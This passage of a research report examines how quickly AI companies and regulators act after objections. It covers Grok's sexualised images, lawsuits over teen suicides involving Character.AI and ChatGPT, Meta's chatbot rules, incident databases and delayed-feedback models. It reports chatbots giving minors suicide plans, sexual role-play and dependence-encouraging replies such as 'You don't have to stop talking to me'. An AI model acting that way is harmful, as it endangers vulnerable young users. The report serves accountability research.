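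Ofcom could investigate only the part of Grok that X had already restricted. On 3 February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, according to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert (2026). The act covers chatbots if they let users interact with one another, provide a search function or produce pornography. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service for making illegal images, because the act does not cover images made that way. The Reuters reporters had got their results from the standalone service only days earlier.

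Ofcom announced on 17 February that its researchers would test X and its Grok account over the following weeks, using accounts and devices Ofcom controlled. On 14 October it narrowed the investigation to illegal content and the handling of reports and complaints about such content. Ofcom had discovered that some accounts with no proof of age could still reach pornography on X, and X corrected this as soon as Ofcom raised it. This is one of the few changes in the episode with a documented cause, but it concerned X's age checks, not Grok's output.

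Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open at the start of December, nearly 11 months after it began. The regulator had not issued a provisional notice, which would set out any breach and let X respond. It had promised another update before the end of the year.

The European Commission is applying a different law, the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the case will examine whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions before adding them to its platform in the EU. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item".

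On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle still treated the Commission's case as undecided. The Commission had fined X €120 million under the same law in December 2025, for unrelated breaches involving deceptive design, advertising and access to data. That decision came two years after the Commission opened proceedings, so the lack of a ruling on Grok after ten months is not unusual.

The EU added a ban on AI "nudification" to the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). According to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026), companies may not offer AI systems in the EU without adequate safeguards against making nonconsensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

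The ban had little visible effect at first. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported a day later that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, though one day is too short to judge enforcement. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that the Commission had also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were keeping such apps from spreading on their platforms.

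Vergnolle doubts that a new prohibition was the best remedy when the EU could have enforced the Digital Services Act more vigorously. However, enforcing the Act requires a long investigation into whether a platform managed its risks, while the ban applies directly to the provider of an AI system, even if users make images in private. The ban could therefore cover the standalone Grok chatbot, which is outside Ofcom's powers.

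It is less clear whether the ban would have covered most of the January images. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the ban for adults as applying to realistic depictions, without consent, of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. Many of the estimated 3 million images showed people in bikinis or underwear. According to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027. That deadline is almost exactly a year after X first limited the feature.

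## Courts and regulators: changes that took months or years

Anyone could count the images Grok's account posted, but often nobody else reads a teenager's private conversation with a chatbot until a parent searches the child's phone after a death. Such harm therefore takes a long time to detect, and the first public objection may be a lawsuit. A company can respond to a lawsuit well before a judge rules. There are four delays to measure separately: from the harm to the filing, and from the filing to the company's own changes, to a ruling, and to a new law taking effect.

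### Character.AI and the end of open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI, which opened to the public in September 2022, lets people talk with invented characters, many of them made by other users. The first known warning came before the company was founded, when Google reportedly refused to release a chatbot that Character.AI's two founders had developed. They left Google in 2021, after the refusal (Fortune, 2025). A lawyer for one of the families that later sued has called that chatbot the precursor of Character.AI. Google made its decision in private, so the refusal does not count here as the first public objection.

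Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October, almost eight months later. According to the newspaper Dawn, she alleged that her son had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died in November 2023, and her parents sued nearly two years later, in September 2025.

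| Date | Event | Days since Garcia's suit |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Garcia sues; Character.AI announces stricter filters for minors and a notice after an hour of chat | 0 |
| 9 December 2024 | Two Texas families sue | 48 |
| 12 December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for users under 18 | 51 |
| 25 March 2025 | Parents can receive a weekly summary of a teenager's activity | 154 |
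| 21 May 2025 | A federal judge lets most of Garcia's claims proceed | 211 |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announces the end of open-ended chat for minors | 372 |
| 25 November 2025 | Deadline for ending it | 399 |
| 7 January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle | 442 |

The zero in the first row overstates the company's speed. New filters take more than a day to design, so Character.AI probably knew that the suit was coming or had already begun the work. The measures it introduced in the first five months also left the disputed activity in place. A 14-year-old could still talk for hours with a character that claimed to love them, though with stricter filters and a weekly email to a parent. Character.AI removed that activity 13 months after Garcia's suit.

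Character.AI cut off minors' access to their companions gradually, limiting them to two hours of chat a day and lowering the limit over four weeks, whereas Replika's users had lost theirs overnight. The company told Fortune (2025) that it was acting at least partly because regulators had asked what teenagers might encounter in such chats. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had begun questioning seven chatbot companies in September, and two US senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before the announcement. The lawsuit had contributed to this pressure, since Garcia had testified to a Senate subcommittee in September, but no one can say how long the company would have waited without the regulators.

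The settlement ended the case before any court decided whether Character.AI was responsible for Setzer's death. It covered families in four states, and the parties did not disclose its terms. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Other companies learned that such a suit could be expensive, but they still did not know which safeguards the law required.

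Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes the chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". In early December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the bidding for its app, brand and AI models, at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million and reports that state regulators are resisting the sale. A court hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

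The buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). This continues to keep minors off the app if the company knows their age, but teenagers who registered as adults will presumably move to the new owner with everyone else. The buyer has promised to maintain Character.AI's safety standards, but it could back out of that promise more easily than it could a court order.

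### From the Raine lawsuit to ChatGPT for Teens

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents found months of conversations in which he had discussed suicide with ChatGPT. They sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August, alleging that its moderation software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. If that is right, the company's systems detected the danger while he was alive, but it had no process for using the flags to get him help.

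Earlier in the month that Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the Center for Countering Digital Hate published tests of ChatGPT using three accounts that posed as 13-year-olds. According to its report, *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, ChatGPT produced a suicide plan within 65 minutes and suicide notes within 72. On the day of the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

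| Date | Change | Time since the Raine suit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | Parental controls, with alerts about suicide and self-harm | 34 days |
| January 2026 | Age prediction | About 5 months |
| 18 August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | 357 days |
| 10 September 2026 | Parental alerts about eating disorders | 380 days |

Parental controls work only if a parent and a teenager link their accounts, and the teenager can undo the link at any time. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, argue from experience with social media that such controls don't help most families, because parents do not understand or adopt them. Age prediction, which is meant to reach everyone else, estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as conversation topics and the hours the person is active, and moves likely minors to the protected version.

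ChatGPT for Teens is a collection of settings, prompts, filters and interface features rather than a separate model. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised that the chatbot would not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it had feelings. It also said that OpenAI was adding alerts about eating disorders. Those alerts started working 23 days later, so a parent who relied on the announcement would have been without them until then.

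### Testing ChatGPT before and after the launch

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute ran a full set of tests on teenage ChatGPT accounts in July and early August 2026. After the launch, it repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, finishing on 28 September. The two rounds used more than 4,000 prompts in total. Raji and Buolamwini used the same method to test face classifiers, with a much longer gap between tests.

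Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports how often ChatGPT's answers to 201 mental health prompts contained each kind of help. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that these prompts, out of 390 different ones, called for a referral to outside help.

| Content of the answer | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
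| A specific kind of health professional | 68% | 58% |
| General medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is about six answers and could easily be chance. The overall drop in hotline referrals is less likely to be chance, but the change varied by topic. The share of answers naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. The Institute had set a 95% threshold for referrals on the five most severe harms, and ChatGPT missed it on three of them.

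These results do not prove that the teen version caused the decline. OpenAI may have updated the underlying model between July and September, and the Institute notes that its tests cannot separate the effects of an update from those of the teen version. OpenAI's new safeguards may have backfired, or something else may have cancelled them out. The Institute also did not calculate how closely its graders agreed with one another.

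However, ChatGPT generally did not give instructions for suicide or self-harm, and it refused all romantic and sexual role-play. The clinicians judged much of its advice sound. In 2025, CCDH's testers had obtained a suicide plan in about an hour. The clinicians and CCDH used different prompts, so comparing their results does not measure improvement, but the results suggest that OpenAI has done more to stop harmful answers than to connect teenagers with people who can help.

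The parental alerts did worse. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent, and played four invented teenagers who spoke openly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and none triggered an alert. In several weeks of other tests, the Institute received four alerts. Two came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two came after the launch, within an hour of testing on those topics.

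The Institute suspects that the system reacts to a pattern built up over weeks rather than to the severity of one conversation. One reason for this design could be that an alert might make things worse if it were a false alarm or went to an abusive parent, like the father of one of the invented teenagers. But if the Institute is right, the parents of a teenager who had used ChatGPT only for homework would get no alert after a first disclosure, however explicit. The Institute found that mental health apps designed for teenagers telephoned a parent within 15 minutes of similar disclosures. Telephone calls might not be feasible for ChatGPT, which has more than a billion weekly users, but an automatic message should be easier.

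OpenAI disputed the results, telling ABC News (*Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026) that most of the testing might have finished before the parental controls were fully active, which would make the findings inaccurate. OpenAI had told the Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive alerts. The Institute checked and found that only some of its accounts had been linked that long. It did not publish how many, so the evidence against the alerts is weaker than "more than a dozen" suggests. Still, the accounts that had been linked long enough produced no alerts either.

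OpenAI has a better defense on age prediction. Testers opened several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and, over seven days, sent about 1,000 prompts about puberty, middle-school homework and locker combinations. ChatGPT sometimes correctly gave the user's age as 13, but it never switched an account to the teen version. OpenAI told Fried (*Not safe for kids*, 2026) that it deliberately waits for several signals, can take up to two weeks to decide, and applies extra but weaker protections in the meantime. The test shows that a child can spend a week with the adult version after stating their age, though it was too short to show that a two-week process fails.

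OpenAI also cited internal data showing that hotline information had appeared more often to users under 18 during the test period. OpenAI and the Institute could both be right, because real conversations differ from test prompts, but OpenAI has not published data that would let outsiders check. Common Sense Media accepts funding from OpenAI, which makes it an unlikely opponent. The Institute also let the company review a draft for factual errors.

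In some areas, OpenAI had changed its written rules for the model without changing the model's behavior much. The rules for users under 18 ban violent role-play even when it is not graphic. When asked to act out a shooting at a carnival, ChatGPT said it would keep the violence non-graphic and then wrote the scene. Both before and after the launch, when a tester mentioned that friends were worried about how much time the tester spent talking to it, ChatGPT replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

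A week after the Institute published its results, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states shared lawyers and their suits contained long identical passages, so they had clearly planned the suits before the report appeared. The families' cases have moved slowly. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reports that families were still pursuing their claims in a San Francisco court on 1 December, 15 months after the Raine suit.

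### Meta's internal chatbot rules

On 14 August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document on what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages earlier that month, after Reuters asked about them. A reporter's questions had prompted the change before any reader could object.

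An internal rule affects users only after the company trains or instructs its chatbots to follow it. On 29 August, 15 days after the article, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or romance with teenagers, and was limiting which AI characters they could use. In October it promised to let parents turn off teenagers' private chats with AI characters. In January 2026, about five months after the article, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to all AI characters while it built a new version.

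These intervals are longer when counted from the first public objection. In April 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors, and Meta restricted some of it at the time. The suspension came nearly nine months after that report. Like Character.AI, Meta tried to make the conversations safer before removing teenagers' access to the characters.

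Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into Meta the day after the Reuters article, and the FTC questioned Meta and the six other companies in September. State attorneys general were also pursuing Meta over the effects of its social networks on teenagers, a dispute they settled in August 2026. Because the changes came during this period, it is impossible to tell from their dates which pressure mattered most.

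In November 2025, Common Sense Media and a Stanford laboratory tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI and judged all four unsafe for teenagers' mental health support, according to Axios' *Chatbots unsafe for teen mental health support* (2025). The results gave little sign that the August training had made Meta's assistant dependable for teenagers in distress. The chatbots often answered a single clear question well. But in longer conversations they missed warning signs and their safeguards weakened, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025). OpenAI had described the same weakness in its own product three months earlier. The test did not cover romantic conversations, so Meta may have done better on the fault that Reuters exposed.

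### Orders that cut off access

Governments can act much faster by restricting access to a system than by asking for better behavior. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, mainly because of privacy concerns. Ten days earlier, a bug had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details, and the authority saw no legal basis for collecting personal data on such a scale to train the model. It also objected that OpenAI did not check users' ages.

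OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day of the authority's order. On 11 April 2023 the authority set out its conditions for lifting the order, and the service returned on 28 April, four weeks after it was blocked. By then OpenAI had expanded its privacy notices, given people a way to object to the use of their data for training, and begun asking Italian users to confirm their age. In December 2024, nearly 21 months after the order, the authority announced its final decision, a fine of €15 million, which OpenAI said it would appeal.

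The authority's complaint about age checks remained unresolved after all of this. OpenAI met the immediate demand in 2023 by asking users to state their age. More than three years later, ChatGPT accepted whatever age testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute gave when registering and never asked for proof. OpenAI had added age prediction by then, but the testers couldn't get it to work within a week.

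The second case began with a government decision, not a public protest. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July, 19 days later. Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, so the concern was national security rather than how the models treated users. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the episode as part of a wider pattern in which the government denies requiring licenses but in practice decides when companies may release their strongest models.

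The withdrawal shows how fast a company can remove a leading model when a government insists, but not how fast a government would act on complaints from the public. The dates record only when access stopped and returned, so they don't show whether Anthropic changed the models in between.

Such orders also affect harmless users. Italy's stopped students and programmers from using ChatGPT because of what OpenAI did with data. Restrictions this broad are hard to maintain, which may be why the Italian and American ones each lasted less than a month. Regulators that leave a service running while they investigate don't cut off these users, but they take longer. Ofcom's case against X, for example, is still unfinished.

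### Slow, and lasting in some respects

The cases give very different answers to the question of how long legal action takes.

| Interval | Case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Death to lawsuit | Raine | 4½ months |
| Death to lawsuit | Setzer | 8 months |
| Death to lawsuit | Peralta | 22 months |
| Lawsuit to new parental controls | Raine | 34 days |
| Lawsuit to the end of the disputed service for minors | Garcia | 13 months |
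| Lawsuit to a ruling that the case could proceed | Garcia | 7 months |
| Lawsuit to a ruling on responsibility | Garcia | None, because the parties settled |
| Lawsuit to a state law in force | Garcia, California | 14 months |
| Regulator's order to loss of access | Italy, ChatGPT | About a day |

California's law on companion chatbots took effect on 1 January 2026. Legislators had cited Setzer's death in arguing for it. Among other things, it requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind known minors at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Fourteen months is quick for legislation, but Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for minors five weeks before the law took effect.

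Character.AI is evidence for the view that legal action is slow but has lasting effects. The company kept its ban through the year after introducing it, and the terms of the bankruptcy sale still exclude minors' accounts. OpenAI has also kept and expanded its parental controls. By contrast, xAI put a disputed instruction back into Grok's prompt about a week after removing it. A company facing a lawsuit has a strong reason to keep a safeguard, because the plaintiffs' lawyers would use its withdrawal against the company.

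The tests of ChatGPT weaken the claim. OpenAI's safeguards lasted in that the menus and settings were still there a year later, but some did little when testers needed them, and ChatGPT named a crisis hotline less often after the newest safeguard was introduced than before. A lawsuit gives a company a reason to introduce safeguards it can describe in court. Parental alerts serve that purpose even if they take three days to arrive instead of three minutes, unless someone outside the company measures the delay.

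Bans on access last longer partly because they are easier to check. A tester can see whether a 15-year-old's account can open a chat with a character, and a model update is unlikely to reverse the ban by accident. Recognizing a crisis depends on the model's judgment in each conversation, which can change with every new version. But neither Character.AI's sale terms nor ChatGPT's teen version solves the problem of children who register as adults.

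Compliance with a law in force is just as hard to verify from outside. The Institute ran its tests from the San Francisco area, where the California law applied. After the launch, it saw two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages, and none in three-hour sessions spread over many chats. These results do not establish a violation, because the law may not treat ChatGPT as a companion chatbot and the law's three-hour clock may restart with each new chat. A regulator would have to run similar tests and then obtain OpenAI's records to determine whether the company complied.

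The Institute's review did produce one quick correction. OpenAI told the testers that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, then added this requirement to its help pages. No outside test has yet shown that the alerts themselves work reliably, so the time to a confirmed fix is still unknown.

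## What incident databases show about how often developers respond

Every case described so far is known because somebody wrote about it at length, so these cases are a poor guide to how often developers respond to objections. Three public databases list thousands of AI failures and give a broader view, although most of their material also comes from the press.

### How a case gets into a database

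The AI Incident Database relies on contributors to submit reports, mostly news articles, of harm or near harm involving an AI system. Editors group these reports by incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents in spring 2026, and that 123 named contributors had made about 84% of the submissions. Volunteers maintain another database, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies). According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), its curators work by hand and accept controversies as well as incidents.

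The OECD's monitor is automated and much larger, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards" (events that could plausibly have led to harm). A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models pick out the relevant ones. The monitor adds articles to an entry for only four days. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* warns that later articles are likely to be listed as separate events. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors a year after Megan Garcia sued, so that change would probably not appear in the entry for the lawsuit.

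An incident reaches these databases only if someone notices the harm, recognizes that AI played a part and makes it public. This happens easily when an American chatbot gives a shocking answer. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalizes certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single victim can afford to pursue the case, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

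Incident databases can miss the vast majority of cases. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries in the AI Incident Database about chatbots that encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They estimated that about 4 million conversations in the United States that year fitted the same description. That estimate could be far off because it applies OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots, but probably not by enough to close the gap.

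The databases also record harms rather than objections. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to leave out general criticism of a product in most cases, and not to treat a chatbot's answer as an incident merely because it is false or offensive. Many complaints about ChatGPT's laziness or coldness would therefore be excluded, even if OpenAI acted on them quickly.

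### The responses on record

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined a March 2025 copy of the AI Incident Database, which contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Since early 2023, the database's editors had been tagging reports that contained a response, which originally meant a public, official statement from the organization that developed or deployed the system. They had tagged 163 reports about 48 incidents, 5% of the total.

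Only five of the 163 reports met that definition, and no company appeared to have submitted one itself. The other 158 included spokespeople's replies to journalists, which often blamed a user or another firm, and the reactions of victims, parents and legislators. The five included Microsoft's apology for Tay and Google's admission that Gemini's historical images contained inaccuracies. Richards and colleagues call such statements proactive because the companies issued them directly, but both followed a public outcry. Google made its statement a day before it stopped Gemini from generating images of people, so the tagged report includes the acknowledgement but not the change.

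The tagged reports cluster in controversial cases. Two incidents account for 49 of the 163 reports, while 25 incidents have just one each. One of the two involved fake nude images of girls at a New Jersey high school and drew in parents, police, the local council and members of Congress. Nobody had identified the developer or deployer of the software. Incidents with an unidentified developer or deployer make up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the 48 incidents with a tagged response. Incidents in which one organization both developed and deployed the system, as is usual for chatbots, make up 45% of the database but only 33% of those with a tagged response. With so few incidents, the second difference could be chance, but there is no sign that having an obvious company to blame makes a recorded response more likely.

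Two other studies used language models to look for a wider range of responses. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC. Popchanovska and colleagues took one news article for each of 9,705 entries across all three databases. They had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, list the actions each article described as following the incident. It found none in 2,803 articles, and a formatting fault removed nine more entries. The model then gave each of the remaining 6,893 entries up to five labels from a list of 32 types of response.

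| Incidents studied | Type of response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 962 from the AI Incident Database | Any report tagged as a response | 5% |
| 1,060 from AIAAIC | Statement by the company or user responsible | 51% |
| 1,060 from AIAAIC | Change to the AI system's design | 10.6% |
| 1,060 from AIAAIC | Product or feature discontinued | 4.4% |
| 6,893 from all three databases | Legal or regulatory action | 33.5% to 44.6%, depending on the database |
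| 6,893 from all three databases | Restriction of the system or its use | 19.5% to 25.2% |
| 6,893 from all three databases | Denial or avoidance | 3.3% to 4.4% |

The last three rows leave out articles in which the model found no response. With those included, restrictions appear in roughly 14% to 18% of entries. The figures for design changes and restrictions come closest to measuring how often developers change something, and both suggest that most recorded incidents lead to no reported change. Legal action, such as a lawsuit or an investigation, is more common, but it is a response by other people rather than by the developer.

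Press coverage makes some of these shares too high and others too low. Reporters can see a lawsuit but rarely learn that engineers have retrained a model. They report explicit denials but seldom silence or delay, so Popchanovska and colleagues think their figure for denial and avoidance is too low.

They also warn that the labels include promises a company may never have kept. For example, their article on the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death reported that OpenAI was working on stronger protections for teenagers, but a year later outside testers were still struggling to trigger ChatGPT's parental alerts. The labels can also be wrong. One entry concerns ChatGPT's false claim that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons. The model labeled it as a restriction because the article mentioned that Apple had suspended an unrelated news tool.

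### Why famous cases make developers look fast

None of the three studies measured how long a response took. The data that Richards and colleagues used include the date of each incident and the publication date of each report, but not the date of any change. If a report describes a change that has already happened, its publication date gives only the latest date the change could have occurred. Popchanovska and colleagues leave recovery time to future work, and their method is more likely to capture early responses because they read only the first report attached to each incident in the AI Incident Database.

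The dates in the databases are often too coarse to distinguish a response within hours from one that took months. *Why We Need to Know More*, an earlier comparison of incident databases, lists only a year for each AIAAIC case. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which combines 1,331 incidents involving children from all three databases, also dates them by year.

Objections that developers ignore are the hardest to find. If a user complains about a chatbot, the company does nothing and the user gives up, reporters have no apology or new version to write about. They do have a story when a company shuts down a chatbot within a day. Tay, Bing, Gemini, GPT-4o and the two Grok failures all led to changes, which is partly why companies published accounts of them.

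*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that incident databases overrepresent large AI companies in the English-speaking world. These companies also have the most staff to deal with a scandal and the most reporters watching them, so their response times may be poor evidence of how quickly small firms respond.

Incident databases can make developers look slower than they are, because a company may quietly fix a fault before many people notice, and no outsider records it. Cases of neglect can also become well known, as when Google Photos still could not find gorillas years after the first complaint. Nobody has measured the net effect of these biases, but an average calculated from well-known corrections leaves out every objection that led to no correction.

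### An example with ten objections

In an invented example, a researcher follows ten objections and records the time from each one to the developer's first change. Five lead to a change, after 1, 2, 7, 30 and 90 days. The other five are censored, meaning that observation ends before any change occurs, after 10, 20, 60, 120 and 200 days.

The five resolved cases took 26 days on average, with a median of 7. Both figures exclude the unresolved half of the objections. Counting those objections as permanently unresolved would also be wrong, since the researcher followed one of them for only 10 days.

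The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, includes each case for as long as someone observed it. On each day with a change, the researcher multiplies the estimated share of cases still unresolved by 1 − *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of changes that day and *n* is the number of cases still unresolved and under observation just before.

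| Day | Event | Cases under observation just before | Estimated share still unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Change | 10 | 9/10 = 90% |
| 2 | Change | 9 | 90% × 8/9 = 80% |
| 7 | Change | 8 | 80% × 7/8 = 70% |
| 10 | Observation ends | 7 | 70% |
| 20 | Observation ends | 6 | 70% |
| 30 | Change | 5 | 70% × 4/5 = 56% |
| 60 | Observation ends | 4 | 56% |
| 90 | Change | 3 | 56% × 2/3 = 37% |
| 120 | Observation ends | 2 | 37% |
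| 200 | Observation ends | 1 | 37% |

Counting only finished cases gives an average response time of 26 days and a median of 7. When unfinished cases are included, an estimated 70% of objections have not led to a change by day 26, and the estimated median rises to 90 days. With ten cases these numbers are very uncertain, but leaving out unfinished cases typically makes responses look faster than they are, because slow cases are more likely to be unfinished when the study ends.

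The method assumes that the cases the researcher stopped following were as likely to get a response as those that remained. If journalists lose interest in a complaint because the developer is ignoring it, that assumption fails and the estimate will overstate how often developers respond.

It also cannot correct for objections that never entered the data. If the databases had missed ten more objections, all ignored for at least 200 days, adding them would raise the estimated share still unresolved after 90 days from 37% to 73%. In this example, the missing cases affect the estimate about as much as the choice of statistical method does.

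### What a sound dataset would record

No public dataset from 2025 or 2026 appears to record how long developers take to make a change after an objection. Some official records come close. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish how many notices of illegal content they receive and the median time they take to act on them. But a platform can remove a post without changing any model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, points out that the published figures do not link actions to particular notices, so outsiders cannot trace a complaint to its outcome. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving certain systems, but Mengesha and colleagues note that authorities have no duty to publish the reports.

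A usable dataset would need at least these fields:

| Field | Reason |
|---|---|
| Product, model version and means of access | The same model can behave differently on a website and through the API |
| Day of onset and of the first objection, with sources | A year is too coarse, and later news stories make the response look faster |
| Any earlier private warning | The company may have had a head start |
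| Day and type of each change, and evidence that it happened | An announcement may come to nothing |
| Link between the change and the objection | Developers release updates for many reasons |
| Day, prompts and results of each outside test | A first change may not fix the problem |
| Last day on which someone checked, and why checking stopped | Censored cases need an end date, and a retired product differs from an ignored complaint |
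| Day of any recurrence | A fast fix may not last |
| Number of outputs or people affected | Delay alone does not measure harm |

How researchers select cases for the dataset matters as much as which fields they record. They would have to select objections before knowing the outcomes. For example, they could draw a random sample of the complaints posted about several chatbots in one week, test which ones they could reproduce, and repeat those tests on fixed dates for a year. Most of the complaints would never become news, so the sample would include the ignored objections that current databases miss.

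## When delayed feedback can still keep a system in check

A correction works only if it arrives before the problem has grown too large or become irreversible. A chatbot that overuses a word does little damage in a month, but a month is far too long if a fault doubles every few days. Even a complete record of response times would therefore not show which delays were too long. Engineers who design automatic controls have calculated how long a correction can wait, and two of their simplest equations show what that limit depends on.

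### A fault that stays the same size

Let *x* be the size of a fault, such as how far a chatbot's flattery exceeds the level its developer wants. The developer keeps measuring the fault and correcting it in proportion to its size, but each correction takes effect only after a delay, τ (the Greek letter tau). The delay runs from the moment the fault has a certain size to the moment a correction for that size works, so it includes the time needed to notice the problem. Then

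dx/dt = −k · x(t − τ)

The left side is the rate at which the fault changes, *k* is the strength of the correction, and x(t − τ) is the size of the fault one delay ago. A negative *x* means the developer has overcorrected and the chatbot is now colder than intended.

When feedback is delayed, the developer acts on old measurements and may keep correcting after the fault has gone. Without the delay, the fault would shrink smoothly to zero however strong the correction was. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020) sets out how the strength of the correction, *k*, multiplied by the delay, τ, determines the outcome.

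| *k* × τ | What happens to the fault |
|---|---|
| Up to 1/e (about 0.37) | It can shrink to zero without overshooting |
| Between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57) | It overshoots back and forth, but the swings die away |
| Exactly π/2 | The swings can continue at the same size |
| Above π/2 | The swings grow without limit |

Wang (2014), in *On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions*, shows that elementary mathematics is enough to find both limits. Substituting e^(λt) into the equation gives λ = −*k*·e^(−λτ). A fault that fades without swinging needs a real, negative λ. Writing *y* for λτ gives *y*·e^*y* = −*k*τ. The left side has a minimum of −1/e, at *y* = −1, so no such solution exists once *k*τ exceeds 1/e.

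The swings stay the same size only when λ is imaginary, written iω. Substituting iω for λ gives ω = k and ωτ = π/2, so *k*τ = π/2. Wang notes that the 1/e condition also appears in studies of how flies and tiger beetles chase their targets.

If corrections take 30 days to work, a developer can remove about 1.2% of the measured fault per day without overshooting. Above about 5.2% per day, each overshoot is larger than the last. With a three-day delay, the developer can remove ten times as much per day. Delay may help explain the swings in ChatGPT's tone, but a single change that is too strong can overshoot even without a delay.

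### A fault that grows in the meantime

Some faults grow while people wait. Requests to Grok for undressed pictures multiplied partly because each public reply showed more users what to ask for. Adding growth at a rate *a* gives

dx/dt = a · x(t) − k · x(t − τ)

The correction now has to be stronger than the growth, so *k* must be greater than *a*. But a stronger correction also overshoots more easily when it comes late. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, use this equation as an example and give the longest delay that a correction of strength *k* can tolerate:

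arccos(a/k) ÷ √(k² − a²)

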